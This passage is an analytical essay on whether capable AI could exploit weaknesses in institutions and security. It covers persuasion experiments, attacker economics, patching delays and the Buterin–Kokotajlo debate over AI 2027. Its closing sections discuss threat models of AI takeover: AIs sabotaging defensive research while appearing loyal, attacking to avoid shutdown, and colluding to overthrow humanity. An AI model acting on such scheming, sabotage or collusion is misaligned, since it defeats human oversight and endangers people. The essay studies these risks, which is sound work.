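| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
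| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to the different groups of humans. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their conversations. They still trailed the AI by about 4 points.

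The AI normally replied within a second, in nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and length, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

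In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The effects had faded when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, its participants received a new £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

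This is strong evidence that AI can outperform skilled people at persuading strangers by text. It doesn't support the more extreme idea that a mind has rare states in which it will obey anyone who finds the right words. The AI's advantage apparently came from supplying many claims quickly, which is an ordinary way to win an argument. Dezfouli's adversary came closer to an exploit because it used regularities in how people learn, but players still chose the other square 30 percent of the time.

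### From a donation to an institution

Controlling an institution requires much more than changing someone's opinion or getting them to donate a few pence. Officials have responsibilities, colleagues and time to check claims, and they often have to justify their decisions in writing. The researchers paid volunteers to hold the conversation, whereas a minister can stop reading. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that security checks may prevent an AI system from reaching its targets at all.

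But a small advantage in persuading individuals can become a large one in a vote. Suppose all nine members of a committee oppose a plan, and an advocate speaks to each of them separately. If he converts each with a probability of 30 percent, roughly the human rate in the experiments, he wins a majority about 10 percent of the time. At the AI's rate of 48 percent, he wins one about 45 percent of the time. If the committee has to be unanimous, he succeeds only about 0.1 percent of the time, even at the AI's rate.

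The calculation favours the attacker, since it assumes that members are as easily persuaded as survey volunteers and don't discuss the matter. The effect fades, but that matters less here because a vote may take place the next day. A committee that later changes its mind can usually reverse the decision, unless it has authorised something irreversible.

An attacker may also be able to exploit people's trust in machines without persuading them of anything. Schneier describes an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a robot guided 26 people badly through a building. In a simulated emergency soon afterwards, all 26 still followed it, and most obeyed when it pointed to a dark room with no clear exit. An official who approves whatever her software recommends may be easier to control than one who must be persuaded.

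### Hundreds of loopholes at once

Schneier objects to relying on courts and officials because they work at the pace of human hackers. Congress took two years to correct the 2017 mistake about military families, though everyone agreed it was a mistake. He doubts that any government could cope if AI systems found hundreds or thousands of tax loopholes. In a shorter article, *Exploring a World of AI Hackers*, he writes that this level of abuse "will overwhelm the underlying systems".

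If a tax authority can close 20 loopholes a year and lawyers find 15, it can keep up indefinitely. If AI systems find 300 a year instead, 280 remain open after one year and 1,400 after five, even though the authority closes 20 every year.

Legislators can partly escape this arithmetic with rules that cover many loopholes at once. Since 2010, for example, American law has denied tax benefits to some transactions that make no real difference to the taxpayer apart from the tax saved. Such a rule can defeat a scheme that nobody has thought of yet, just as a defence of KataGo would have to defeat new attacks. But somebody still has to examine each scheme. If a taxpayer saves $100,000 with a scheme that would fail in court and has a one in twenty chance of an audit, he will repay only $5,000 on average, before any penalties. As the number of schemes grows, a fixed number of auditors can examine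 a smaller share of them.

Pausing a system takes less work than repairing it. A stock exchange can halt trading without knowing which orders caused the trouble, but tax collection and elections are harder to pause.

Schneier's point about tempo is sound, and it strengthens the premise of time for attacks on rules. It does less to support the premise of scale. Hundreds of tax loopholes would cost governments a lot of money, but they wouldn't kill anyone directly. Sadler and Sherburn accept that legal zero-days may not be catastrophic alone, but worry that an AI system might save them up and use them to obstruct the response to another emergency. Legal systems differ, so an attacker trying to paralyse every government at once would need flaws in many of them. In an emergency, officials might also carry on and leave the legal question for later, as Australia's government did in 2017 while the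 High Court considered its members' citizenship.

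## What it shows that the world has survived human attackers

Thieves, spies and armies have attacked the world's institutions for centuries, and most of those institutions still work. This is the best evidence critics of the fragility argument have, because it comes from millions of people searching for weaknesses. Surviving accidents alone may be weak evidence that a system would survive such a search. By the likelihood calculation given earlier, even ten skilled attackers who all fail can be strong evidence that a system is sound.

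That calculation counts only people who attempted the outcome in question. Many thieves have tried to rob banks, so the survival of banks is good evidence that theft cannot easily ruin them. Hardly anyone has tried to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Suppose there have been a million capable attackers, each with a one in a million chance of wanting such a catastrophe, and anyone who wanted it had a 10 percent chance of causing it if the world had a suitable weakness. If the weakness exists, the chance that nobody used it is (1 − 10^-7)^(10^6), or about 90 percent. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore only 1.1 times as likely in a world without the weakness, and someone who began with even odds should be about 52 percent confident that the weakness does not exist. If all million attackers had wanted the catastrophe, its absence would be overwhelming evidence that the weakness does not exist.

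Nuclear-armed governments are the clearest case of potential attackers who held back. For decades at least two governments have been able to destroy most of the world's large cities within a day, and none has done so. They had little to gain and expected retaliation, so the cities' survival is evidence of the governments' restraint and doesn't show that cities can withstand nuclear weapons.

A few attackers have wanted to kill on a vast scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that expected the end of the world, had money and trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a roof in Tokyo, but it had grown a harmless strain, and nobody is known to have died. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway two years later killed more than a dozen people. These attacks are evidence that mass killing is hard for a small, determined group, but weaker evidence that it would be hard for a more careful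 attacker who checked the strain.

### Why most weaknesses go unused

Attackers also leave most ordinary weaknesses alone. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, ask why everyone on the Internet, then about two billion people, isn't hacked every day. In one survey they cite, 90 percent of respondents reused passwords across accounts, 41 percent shared passwords, and 14 percent had never changed their banking password. If attackers exploited every weak link, most of these people would lose their accounts repeatedly. Yet estimates put the share of users who have an account hijacked in a given year below 5 percent.

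There are far too few attackers for each user to face one who studies them and persists until something works, which is how attacks are usually pictured. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. Most attackers therefore target people in bulk, and a bulk attack has to be profitable on average, counting the attempts that fail.

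Florêncio and Herley's example is a customer whose bank password is her dog's name. Suppose it takes $10 worth of work to find out a person's dog's name and try it, the name opens one account in ten, and the thief gets $1,000 out of one in twenty of the accounts he opens. He spends $10 per person and takes in $5 on average. Attacking a million people would cost him $10 million and bring in $5 million, even though he would get $1,000 from each of 5,000 people.

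He would do well if he could pick out the 5,000 in advance, but rare victims are hard to recognise. Suppose one person in a hundred is worth attacking, and a thief knows signs so good that 90 percent of the people who show them are worth attacking. If only one person in 100,000 is worth attacking, that share falls to about 0.9 percent. (Herley gives 0.09 percent, but he uses an approximation that fails when the starting figure is 90 percent.) The thief also needs many known victims to learn the signs. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who puts effort into each target does best when wealth is both visible and concentrated in a few people.

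Thieves who get into a bank account also have trouble getting money out of it. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method nobody can reverse. A thief can use each mule only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce, so Herley thinks the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. Spam pays poorly too. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned about $2.7 million from it.

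Bulk attackers are also slow to adopt new methods. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite evidence that attackers on the web use only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. They explain this by the up-front cost of writing an exploit. An attacker who already has an exploit for one version of a program gains almost nothing from a second, because it opens the same machines. He does better to wait until enough owners have repaired the first flaw, which can take more than six months. The researchers report that records of two million attacks, collected by the security company Symantec, support these predictions.

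Their model excludes attackers who don't mind hard work, and the small number of groups that pick a few valuable targets, study them and look for new flaws. For people who aren't such targets, Herley concludes that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable, but because they are not targeted".

### When attempts become cheap

Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that defenders win when breaking into a system costs more than it is worth, so they don't need to make it invulnerable. This is sensible advice, but it makes safety depend on the attacker's costs. If a program can find a dog's name and try it as a password for ten cents, an attack on a million people costs $100,000 instead of $10 million and still brings in $5 million, so it becomes profitable even though the passwords are as strong as before.

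Cheaper attempts also make victims easier to select. If one person in 100,000 is worth attacking, a thief who must succeed once in every 20 attempts to make a profit needs signs that are 5,000 times as common among good victims as among everyone else. If each attempt becomes a thousand times cheaper, he needs one success in 20,000, and signs that are five times as common are enough. Herley compares the thief's problem with mammograms, which flag about 94 percent of women who have breast cancer and 6.5 percent of those who don't, a ratio of 14.5. A test that accurate would be good enough for the thief only after his attempts became cheaper.

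In a personal blog post, *Failure got cheap*, Vauda similarly concludes that if costs fall by a factor of a thousand, attackers can rely on the number of attempts instead of choosing their targets carefully. That is too simple for theft, because making attempts cheaper doesn't increase the number of money mules. Attacks on millions of people are also conspicuous, as Herley notes, so they alert defenders and attract competing criminals.

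These limits matter much less to an attacker who doesn't want money. Someone who wants to wipe a hospital's records, for example, doesn't need a mule. Herley restricts his analysis to financial crime and says that other attackers often succeed as soon as they get in. One of his examples is the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and erased several of his devices. Honan suffered no direct financial loss, and Herley argues that the attackers would have struggled to make money from the break-in, but they easily destroyed his data.

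Human attackers also compete with one another and fear prison. The agents that broke into Hugging Face shared what they learned, and hundreds joined the same attack. An AI system has no reason to fear prison, though it might avoid risks that could lead people to shut it down. We can therefore learn little from the human record about attackers who cooperate well and cannot be deterred in the usual ways.

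### Fraud that companies accept

Banks and shops tolerate weaknesses that a security specialist would want to remove. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had worked for a firm that advised companies on fraud, had seen that even large, successful companies can be bad at preventing it. But the commenter doubted that this was a strategic mistake, since fraud was a tiny fraction of the companies' yearly costs and would ruin them only if it grew a hundredfold. The commenter added that if security experts were right, the world's financial system would be about to collapse.

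PayPal, the online payment company, is a good example of a flawed system that survived. STVP's *Coping with Fraud* (2024), a transcript of a much older talk by someone from the company, reports that fraud peaked at well above 1 percent of the money PayPal handled. The speaker thought Visa at one point had the right to stop PayPal from processing card payments, because so much fraud suggested that PayPal itself was cheating people. The rate fell to about 0.49 percent by the middle of 2001 and about 0.37 percent by the end of that year, when the average for online payments was about 1 percent. At the time of the talk it was about 0.27 percent and still falling.

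A company may have good reasons not to push its fraud rate to zero. It could eliminate fraud by never trusting anyone, but Bits about Money's *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* explains that companies have to weigh fraud losses against the trouble that checks cause honest customers. For example, a shop with $10 million in sales might cut its fraud losses from $50,000 to $10,000 with stricter checks. But if the checks drive away 2 percent of its customers and it makes 30 cents on each dollar of sales, it loses $60,000 in profit to save $40,000.

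This is a good reason to doubt that a system with known weaknesses must soon collapse. But the argument depends on losses being small, frequent and easy to count. PayPal could watch its fraud rate each month and change its methods when the rate rose. A company that loses 0.3 percent of its value to fraud every year has the same average loss in the first year as one with a 0.3 percent chance each year of losing everything. The first company can carry on indefinitely if it earns more than it loses, but the second has a 26 percent chance of failing within a century. The second also has a 97 percent chance of getting through its first ten years without any loss, so for a long time it will probably look safer.

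The commenter's argument therefore depends on whether fraudsters will suddenly become more numerous or more powerful, a question the commenter also raises. The Financial Access Initiative reports that in 2026 the US Treasury Secretary and the Chair of the Federal Reserve called a meeting with the heads of the twenty largest American banks about threats from advanced AI models. The meeting shows that officials took the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how likely it was. The Initiative also asks who will help the credit unions and community banks, which were not invited and presumably have less money to spend on their defences.

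### Whether specialists would have found the flaws already

Critics of stories in which an AI takes over by hacking often reply that, in a competitive world, specialists with purpose-built tools would have found any flaw worth billions before the AI did, and someone would have used or repaired it. By the same reasoning, criminals have already infected the computers that are easy to infect, so a newcomer would have to compete for them.

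The argument is reasonable for flaws that are easy to find and easy to sell, but it assumes that people repair or openly use whatever they find. An industry exists that finds flaws and sells them to buyers who keep them secret. Vauda reports that one buyer, Crowdfense, offers up to $7 million for a complete method of breaking into an iPhone and up to $5 million for Android. Prices that high suggest that such methods are rare and hard to develop, which supports the critics. But specialists have been searching these phones for years, and the offers make sense only if the buyer expects some flaws to remain.

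A method of stealing from a bank has many potential buyers, but a method of causing a catastrophe that would also kill the buyer has almost none. Few specialists therefore have a reason to look for such a catastrophic method, so their failure to report one is weak evidence that none exists.

AI systems have now found flaws that specialists had either missed or kept to themselves. *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic announced its model Mythos and reported that the model had discovered many previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is the company's own account, but it fits the earlier example of a program that looks nearly safe until a better searcher finds many flaws in it.

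The post also warns that a small team runs LessWrong and that nobody should treat the site as well defended. Many organisations are in the same position, and some may have stayed safe mainly because nobody thought them worth attacking.

### Whether anything could count against the forecast

The replies so far explain why the world's survival should not reassure us much. But if every year of survival can be explained away, the forecast may not be testable. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley 2016) identifies this problem in computer security. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure. Herley had used the same six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't refute the claim that someone will guess it, because that could still happen tomorrow, and the claim can't be refuted unless it comes with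 a date.

Replacing "will" with "can" doesn't help. In Herley's analysis, the claim that a bad outcome can happen unless we take some precaution means only that whatever we haven't made impossible is possible. He also warns against conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which are so elastic that nobody can show they have been met. The forecast of a fragile world, that a sufficiently capable optimizer could cause a catastrophe, has both features. If a particular system tried and failed, a defender of the forecast could always reply that it wasn't capable enough.

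Herley's main worry is that precautions will pile up if a newly imagined attack can justify adding one and no observation can justify dropping one. Someone with a hundred accounts who follows the rule of using a different random password for each, and never writes any down, would have to remember 4,525 random bits even if the passwords were only modestly strong. That is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Each password protects against a real danger, but almost no one could remember them all. People also can't rank their precautions if the only argument for each is that something bad might happen without it.

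This criticism weakens the forecast of a fragile world more than it weakens the practice of removing assumptions. A designer who decides to store password hashes does most of that work once, and Herley says that waste matters less when the costs are mostly one-off. But a government that wants to protect its country from every conceivable attack by a superintelligence has no clear point at which to stop adding defenses.

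An untestable claim can still be true. Herley gives the example of lifeboats. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks, but that doesn't make lifeboats useless. No number of quiet years could prove the opposite claim, that the world is robust against every optimizer. One catastrophe would refute it, but too late to be of any use. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends that security researchers improve their claims through counterexamples, as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos recommended for science and mathematics. That works well for a claim that a program is secure, because someone can break the program, learn from it and carry on.

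### Remembered failures and forgotten successes

Selective memory also distorts people's estimates. Critics of the security mindset complain that specialists gain credit for the failures they predicted and lose none for predicted failures that never happened. If someone publishes a list of twenty possible disasters, each with an independent 10 percent chance of happening, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will happen. The author will then look farsighted, even though on average about eighteen of the twenty will not have happened.

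Florêncio and Herley give several examples of disasters that did not happen. Researchers had described the chip-and-PIN system for bank cards as broken, yet it handled hundreds of millions of transactions a day with apparently manageable fraud. When security researcher Dan Kaminsky disclosed a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses, nearly half of the machines that run it had not yet been fixed. Yet practically nothing happened, and few people would remember either case as a success.

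Other omissions make the world look safer than it is. A spy who copies a ministry's files without leaving a trace never appears in lists of breaches, and companies have reasons to hide their failures. Reported breaches are therefore a poor basis for estimating how fragile systems are. A better estimate would come from choosing a group of systems in advance, having people attack all of them, and counting how many withstand the attacks.

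The claim that an attack could come by a route nobody can name raises a similar difficulty. It has some historical support, since nobody identified the relay attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol for seventeen years, and experts misjudged the Sendmail and Apache flaws. But if a defender of the forecast responds to every blocked route by saying another exists, no evidence can count against the forecast.

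The claim can be tested if defenders list every attack route they can think of before an exercise, and someone then counts the successful attacks that used an unlisted route. If 50 exercises produced no such attack, we could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 6 percent for attackers of that ability. If ten of the 50 produced one, it would be fair to expect more surprises, at least against similar targets. Forecasters should be willing to say how often surprises happen, but it is too much to ask them to name the exact route in advance.

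### Observations that would change the odds

Both sides can make predictions about exercises far short of a catastrophe. Suppose a team of AI agents tries to cause a blackout on a realistic copy of a regional power grid run by real operators. A believer in fragility gives the agents a 50 percent chance on each attempt, and a sceptic gives them 5 percent. One success would favour the believer by a factor of 10. Five failures in five independent attempts would favour the sceptic by a factor of (0.95/0.5)^5, or about 25. Someone who thinks each result is as likely under one view as under the other would learn nothing from the exercise, and should say so beforehand.

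To avoid relying on the vague phrase "sufficiently capable", both sides would have to agree in advance on which model to test and by what date they expect a result. They could then repeat the test with each new model. If fragility depends on the optimizer's ability, success should become more common as models improve. A success rate that stayed near zero through several large improvements would be hard to reconcile with the forecast, although its defenders could still claim that a sharp change will come later.

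Other observations bear on single premises of the argument:

| Premise | Would raise confidence in the forecast | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Each stronger model finds many serious flaws in code that earlier models had already searched | Stronger models search the same code and find almost nothing new |
| Aim | Agents doing ordinary work, such as bookkeeping, attack outsiders | Close monitoring of millions of ordinary tasks finds no such attacks |
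| Transfer | Agents get past officials and procedures by routes that defenders had not listed | Agents defeat software easily but rarely the people who supervise it |
| Scale | One attack disables many organisations that seemed to have nothing in common | Break-ins become far more common but stay local, and victims recover within days |

The rate of hijacked accounts is another useful indicator. If attackers' costs are what protects careless users, as Florêncio and Herley argue, cheap AI should push the yearly rate well above 5 percent unless defences also improve. If attempts become much cheaper, defences stay the same and the rate stays low, something else must be protecting people, and the world is probably sturdier than the economic explanation implies. Either result would be much better evidence about theft than about catastrophe.

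Years without a catastrophe from advanced AI would have the same limitation as evidence as years without one from human attackers. If no AI system has tried to cause a catastrophe, we learn little about whether an attempt would succeed. Exercises are more informative because the attackers in them are trying. An exercise in which capable agents have every incentive to succeed and still fail would be better evidence of robustness than many years in which nobody attacked.

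## Whether defenders can find and fix weaknesses first

If AI agents blacked out a copy of a power grid, the operators would learn what to repair on the real one. The premise of time, that the optimizer acts before anyone repairs the weakness it uses, therefore needs a reason why defenders would not find and repair that weakness first. Defenders own the system, so they can examine it before an attacker sees it, and they can often buy the same tools attackers use.

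*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages for both attackers and defenders. Attackers need only one success and choose when to strike, while defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems reliable. But there are more defenders than attackers, attacks take time, and an attacker has to get through all the defences. We can't tell from these advantages alone which side gains when AI makes it easier for everyone to search for weaknesses.

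### When both sides search harder

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and the developer search for them independently, each finding any given flaw with probability p. The developer fixes every flaw she finds, so the attacker can use a flaw only if he finds it and she misses it. The chance of this is p(1 − p) for each flaw, so the chance that he ends up with at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20.

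| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a flaw the developer missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

When the attacker and the developer each find only a few of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so almost everything the attacker finds is useful to him. When both find nearly all of the flaws, the developer has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

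How safe a program is depends on how many flaws it has, even when both sides search equally well. With 1,000 flaws instead of 20, an attacker is almost certain to have a useful one even if both sides find 99 percent of them. Both sides would have to find about 99.98 percent to bring the attacker's chance down to 18 percent. The result helps defenders much more when flaws are sparse. It also assumes equal skill. If the attacker finds 99 percent of the 20 flaws and the developer finds only 90 percent, the attacker's chance is about 88 percent.

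Better tools may eventually make software safe, but attackers do best in the intermediate stage, which may last for years. A few bad years may be tolerable if the attackers are thieves. But if one of them could do something irreversible, that safety would come too late.

### Waiting for the repair

The calculation also assumes that a flaw disappears as soon as the developer finds it. But she still has to write a fix, and everyone with a copy has to install it. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

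Suppose that each month, half of the computers still without the fix receive it. The exploit writers in RAND's study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, by which time about 60 percent of the computers would still be vulnerable. If an AI system could write the exploit in one day, about 98 percent would still be vulnerable. Faster exploit writing can therefore favour attackers even when defenders find the flaw first.

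Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows' file-sharing system on 14 March 2017. On 12 May, 59 days later, a program called WannaCry used that flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and lock their files. Hospitals in England had to cancel appointments. At the end of June another program, NotPetya, used the same flaw and caused billions of dollars in damage.

Owners sometimes have good reasons to delay installing updates. An update can stop a hospital's scanner from working, and a faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers at once. Automatic updates shorten the delay, but they also make the system that distributes them a valuable target for attackers.

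Some organisations are always late to install security fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about these "trailing-edge" organisations, and warns that AI could greatly increase the number of attacks by replacing the human labour that now limits it. A computer that never receives updates becomes less safe when developers get better at finding weaknesses, because attackers can learn another way in from each published fix.

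AI may also speed up repairs by writing and testing fixes, but users still need time to replace the faulty version. Developers avoid that delay entirely only if they find the flaw before releasing the program, as SQLite's developers did with Google's help in 2024. Hopes for a world that favours defenders depend heavily on searching for flaws before release.

### A scenario in which only one side improves

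Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, sets out such hopes in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an American company called OpenBrain races against a Chinese rival and wrongly concludes that its AI is loyal. An AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and in 2030 kills almost everyone with engineered diseases.

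Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they are, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029 in the same scenario. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then. He doesn't expect superhuman AI as early as 2027, and says his arguments become stronger the longer it takes.

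Buterin's first case is disease. An airborne disease keeps spreading if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4. Telling people immediately that they are infected, so that they can isolate, could cut it by a factor of 3, and even crude ways of strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a factor of 18 would be only just enough.

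The factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures work everywhere. If a fifth of transmission happens in places without them, then even an 18-fold reduction elsewhere would leave total transmission at 0.2 + 0.8/18, or about 24 percent of its original level. After that reduction, by a factor of about 4, measles would still spread easily among people without immunity. Buterin agrees that many of his measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but points out that the scenario doesn't take place in today's world.

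He argues that an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail, though he doesn't claim that people would escape such an attack unharmed. Suppose the AI values its current position at 70 and complete control at 100, and would lose everything if it failed. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 70 percent, so defences that lowered the chance from 95 to 60 percent would deter it. That is much easier than achieving perfect protection. But an AI that expected people to shut it down soon would value its position much less and might attack even at poor odds.

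### Verified software and loyal assistants

Buterin also thinks software will favour defenders in the end, though he admits this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among cybersecurity experts. In the short term, an attacker with the only superhuman bug finder would find many flaws. Once everyone has such tools, developers can run them before each release, or use AI to prove that code meets its specification. He expects flaws to remain in programs that matter little, and in those where the hard part is working out what people want. He doesn't think either exception applies to whether an attacker can take control of the systems that keep us alive.

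Part of his evidence is a graph of falling bug rates in code written with the best security techniques. It comes from a survey that an AI research tool produced, so it deserves limited weight. A lower rate also doesn't guarantee fewer bugs, because developers who make a tenth as many mistakes per line but write ten times as much code produce the same total. But the bugs that matter are those in the small share of code that critical systems rely on, and one of the techniques he recommends is keeping that share small.

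Buterin also argues against pessimists that if a hundred million superintelligent copies of an AI could not write code without serious flaws, superintelligence must be far less powerful than AI 2027 supposes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence could do almost anything except defend. It is weaker against someone who thinks defence is the harder task, since finding one flaw takes much less than ruling out every flaw. The proof about the fortress's password program, for example, was correct but did not cover the timing of the program's replies. Buterin partly anticipates this by calling for verified hardware as well as verified software.

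He recommends countering persuasion with more varied sources of information and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their interests. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an analyst only slightly less capable. He cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone as an early example. He thinks it might be enough at first to give these assistants to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions. An assistant that checked factual claims would probably have helped the participants in the British persuasion experiments.

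Buterin says that these defences, at least at scale, depend on three conditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run the world's physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
2. Consensus-1 cannot immediately hack and disable every other country's defences.
3. Consensus-1 does not control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the first condition could go either way, depending on choices people make over the next few years. He thinks many pessimists are wrong to treat the other two as hopeless.

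### Defences from an untrustworthy supplier

Kokotajlo (2025) answered the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario, that more time would allow better defences, and that building a single dominant AI is dangerous. His main objection is that the scenario contains no second side. He imagines that the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors during 2028, and that almost all the inventions of 2028 and 2029 then come from AI systems that share the wrong goals.

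For the same reason, he doubts that anyone would have a loyal assistant. In that ending, people never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The Chinese company's AI might be nearly as capable, but it is untrustworthy too, and American leaders wouldn't rely on it anyway.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, added that if a single defence stood in the way of a takeover, the AI systems could fail to develop it or develop it poorly. He also doubted that having more companies would solve the problem, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Extra companies make it much more likely that at least one AI is trustworthy only if their results are fairly independent. The Go programs that lost to the same attack are a small precedent for shared failure.

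Demski also argued that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method of killing people than any we can think of. That may be true, but it counts equally against every proposed defence, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

Yudkowsky had not read the essay when he commented, but he objected to the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. He also noted that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in fast defences.

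His examples support the claim that defences often arrive late, particularly when nobody profits from providing them. They don't show that this always happens, since software companies repair many flaws before anyone exploits them. Societies also usually survive a late defence, because the first disaster leaves enough people to learn from it. The argument works only if the first disaster is too large for that, so it relies on the premise of scale as well as the premise of time.

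Tom Davidson thought an AI would find it hard to sabotage defensive research without revealing itself. Employees who didn't want to die could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and ask the AI for its own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be evidence that it was holding back, and the employees could train it to stop.

Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AI to OpenAI, which doesn't carry out many of the governance reforms that outside experts would recommend to prevent a concentration of power. This hasn't persuaded the public that the company is evil, because people can't easily tell bad intentions from ordinary differences of opinion. Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison was too pessimistic if the whole company wanted the defences. The AI would then face pressure like what OpenAI would face if the American government and most of civil society demanded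 reform, rather than just a few charities.

Kokotajlo accepted that this would be different, but he expects the company's leaders to trust their AI and only a few junior employees to worry. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how suspicious developers remain when an AI appears useful and well behaved. Incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face have presumably made some developers more careful.

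### What a lead of six months is worth

Even if one company built a trustworthy AI, it might be behind its competitors. Kokotajlo fears that a defender six months behind would lose, because the stronger system could think of a strategy the weaker one had missed or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that.

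In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin gave a reason why such a gap might matter. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth accelerates, a small lead becomes a larger one. A competitor six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable if AI capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. He thought the worst case was a sudden leap that the first discoverer could immediately use to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

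Davidson thought a six-month delay would be fine, because building physical infrastructure across the world would take years, as would an AI takeover. If both sides need four years to build their factories and equipment, a six-month lead is an eighth of that time. He also concluded that a world where one company builds a trustworthy AI and the others don't is less hopeless than it looks, which is a reason not to merge all AI projects into one.

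Slow construction hinders attackers who need factories, robots or armies. It does little to stop an attack that requires only software or persuasion, which could be over before defenders had installed any air filters. Slow construction also hinders defenders, who would have to put sensors and filters into most of the world's buildings. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they start early, and they could start now, because most of Buterin's near-term measures don't require superhuman AI.

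Kokotajlo agreed that the three conditions could be enough to prevent a sudden total victory, but not to win the war that follows. For example, France's power grid might withstand hacking by a superintelligence, but France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

### Whether the AI systems would side with one another

Davidson hopes for several competing projects, but Finnveden argued that if there are several untrustworthy superintelligences and no trustworthy one, they will probably be both able and motivated to cooperate, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. In that case, more competing projects would mean more AIs in the conspiracy.

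A commenter replied that one of the AI systems might do better by joining the humans. If three AI systems won together, each might get a third of the world's future resources, but one that helped humanity defeat the other two might ask for 80 percent. Thane Ruthenis, who also works on AI alignment, answered that people can't make a real deal with a superintelligence because they can't enforce it. Ruthenis argued that the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful, and that any tool it gave them for checking its honesty would be compromised.

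Davidson sided with the commenter. He argued that a single informer can expose a conspiracy, and that humans' promises are more credible because humans have laws and courts they want to uphold. An AI planning to break the law and deceive everyone is a poor partner for the other conspirators. He compared this with revolutions, whose leaders often turn on one another after destroying the rule of law.

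Suppose five AI systems are plotting together, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting the plot. The plot then stays secret about a third of the time. But systems trained in the same way may all make the same decision, which makes it less likely that at least one is trustworthy enough to inform on the others. If they always decide alike, the plot stays secret 80 percent of the time.

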